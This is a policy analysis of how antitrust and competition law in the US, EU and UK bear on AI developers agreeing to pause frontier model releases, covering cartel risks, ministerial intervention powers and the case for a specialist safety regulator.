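Suppose the same two developers agree not to release any model more capable than their current ones for six months, unless it passes a set of tests. Customers would have to wait for better products. A US court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output and condemn it under the per se rule, whatever its purpose.

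The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the delay. Felstead discusses four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to stop when one of their models fails a test | High |
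| Shared auditor | Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to stop when any client's model fails | Considerable, though fixed tests and an independent auditor may persuade a court to use the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for obeying it |

An agreement whose main benefit is to outsiders might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to discuss prices until a client had chosen one of them. They argued that competition on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this, because the rule of reason doesn't allow companies to argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers who said that competition made them release models too early would be making much the same argument.

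New guidelines that promised to apply the rule of reason would therefore help shared tests more than a joint delay. Felstead's proposal to change the National Cooperative Research and Production Act would help a joint delay more than the guidelines would. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, and he would make an exception for pauses that reduce a specific risk.

This matters for the proposals that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Neither company promised to sell less, so the antitrust risk seems low.

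Coordination on pace is much riskier if the companies arrange it themselves. Even a public suggestion can lead to an antitrust case. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its main rival to stop competing on price. The FTC didn't have to show that the rival had accepted. A public appeal for safety is very different from an offer to raise prices, but a chief executive who named a release date and asked competitors to wait until then would be taking a risk. Companies can more safely ask the government to slow everyone down, because US antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying.

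In Europe, developers could at least argue that an agreed delay met the four conditions. They would have to explain why each couldn't delay on its own. OpenAI shelved a model on its own in September 2026, and an authority might take this as evidence that an agreement is unnecessary, as ACM did with the better chicken that supermarkets already sold. The developers could reply, as van der Veer did, that an occasional voluntary step doesn't remove the fear of losing customers. They would also have to show that they still competed in other ways, for example on the price of existing models.

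An exemption in Europe wouldn't protect frontier AI developers from an American antitrust lawsuit. The CMA's draft guidance accepted that banks could agree not to finance fossil-fuel projects, yet Travers Smith points out that financial companies' climate groups had faced allegations of breaking US antitrust law. Most frontier developers sell in both places, so they would probably follow the stricter rule.

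More directly, a UK minister can use Schedule 3 of the Competition Act 1998 to exclude an agreement from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". In 2020 ministers used this power to let supermarkets share information about stocks and staff, but not prices, during the pandemic. A similar order could permit a particular pause without anyone having to calculate the buyers' share of a tiny reduction in risk. In the US, Felstead points to section 708 of the Defense Production Act, under which the president can approve voluntary agreements for national defence and give companies a defence against antitrust claims.

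### When a safety agreement hides a cartel

Companies have used worthy causes as cover for price coordination before. In 2011 the European Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever €315 million for a detergent cartel with Henkel, which escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The companies had been working together on a plan to make detergents less harmful to the environment, and used it to coordinate prices, including by not lowering them when packages became smaller.

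AI developers could do something similar with a pause. Suppose two companies expect a price war as soon as both release new models. Agreeing to a six-month delay would let them keep selling their existing models at the old price and spend less on marketing, while telling the public they are being careful. The agreement might protect nobody if the new models were safe, or if a third developer released an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

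An agreement can also prevent improvements in safety. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The carmakers had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on doing so. AI developers that adopted common safety tests might likewise agree, openly or not, that none of them would do more than the minimum.

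Felstead wants any exception for pauses to apply only to specific dangers and to be transparent, temporary and open to review. The Law Reform Institute's draft would let the US authorities ask a court to stop anti-competitive conduct even where the exemption applied. An independent auditor using fixed tests would make it harder for the developers to choose a convenient moment to pause.

These safeguards would catch an obvious abuse, but they depend on somebody outside the companies who understands the tests. A competition authority could notice that both developers had raised prices by 15% during a pause. It would be much less able to judge whether a model's score on a biology test justified extending the pause by another three months.

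### The minister's power in a market investigation

Under section 139 of the Enterprise Act 2002, a government minister can intervene in a market investigation if a public interest consideration may be relevant. Section 153 lists only one such consideration, national security, which includes public security. The minister can intervene during a market study or within four months of the start of an investigation.

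A minister can add a consideration to the list by an order that both Houses of Parliament approve. The minister may intervene over a consideration that isn't yet listed if he or she believes it should be, but must then try to add it. The order can apply to a case that has already begun.

No minister seems to have used the power in a market investigation since it took effect in 2003. The similar power over mergers shows how quickly a minister could use it. In September 2008, when the bank HBOS was close to collapse, the government intervened in its takeover by Lloyds on the grounds of financial stability, which was not yet on the list of grounds for intervening in mergers. Parliament approved the addition in October, and by the end of the month the minister had cleared the deal despite official advice that it could harm competition. In 2020 the government added the ability to fight public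 health emergencies to that list.

In the usual version of the procedure, the CMA still decides whether any feature of the market harms competition. The minister then has 90 days to decide whether the public interest is relevant. If it is, the minister can choose the remedy in place of the CMA; otherwise, the case goes back to the CMA.

Since 2014, the minister has been able to intervene during a market study to ask for a broader investigation, covering the public interest as well as competition, and to appoint experts to advise the CMA. But on the natural reading of section 141A, the CMA considers whether a market feature is against the public interest only after finding that it harms competition.

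### Using the power for AI safety

A minister could deal with the worst dangers without adding anything to the list. The present wording on national and public security would cover AI help with biological weapons or attacks on power stations. It probably wouldn't cover fraud with cloned voices, so the minister would need to add a consideration such as the safety of AI systems.

The power would be most useful for preventing a competition remedy from making AI more dangerous. Suppose the CMA finds that a developer harms competition by offering its best model through only one cloud company, and plans to make the developer supply copies to five others. Each extra copy would give thieves another target. The minister could instead require the developer to serve the other cloud companies' customers from its own secure computers, which might help competition a little less but would keep the model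 in one place.

The minister could use the power only if the CMA first found harm to competition, however badly developers had tested their models for safety. The broader version would have the same gap.

Political judgement is another difficulty. A minister who wanted to please a large investor could describe its market power as good for national security, on the grounds that a single British champion is easier to supervise. The minister would need Parliament's approval to add a new consideration, but not to rely on national security, although the courts could still review the decision.

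### The case for a specialist regulator

In air travel, for comparison, the Competition Commission made BAA sell airports but did not decide how often airlines should inspect their engines. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates safety, and it doesn't have to show that an unsafe airline faces too little competition before it acts.

A similar regulator for frontier AI could set standards for every developer, including a small newcomer in a competitive market. It could employ people who know how to test models and could inspect companies continuously, whereas a market investigation ends after 18 months or two years. It could also act openly to protect third parties, without first calculating how much of the harm from a disaster would fall on the companies' customers.

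If the regulator could order all developers to delay a dangerous kind of model, they would no longer need to negotiate a pause with one another. This is the legal requirement in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, and it removes the antitrust problem and much of the opportunity for a cartel. Developers would still benefit from clear permission to share test results, because they might find a danger before the regulator did.

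A regulator could also create competition problems. If safety checks cost £20 million a year, a company with £10 billion in sales would hardly notice, while a start-up might give up. The largest developers might also supply most of the regulator's information and staff, and persuade it to adopt rules that suit them. The CMA would be well placed to warn about these problems. It should have to ask the regulator before ordering a developer to share a dangerous model.

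A British regulator would also have limited reach. It could stop a developer from selling an unsafe model in the UK, but it couldn't easily stop an American company from training one in Texas, or a criminal abroad from using it against people in Britain. The CMA has the same problem with chip companies. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but has no power to block a release.
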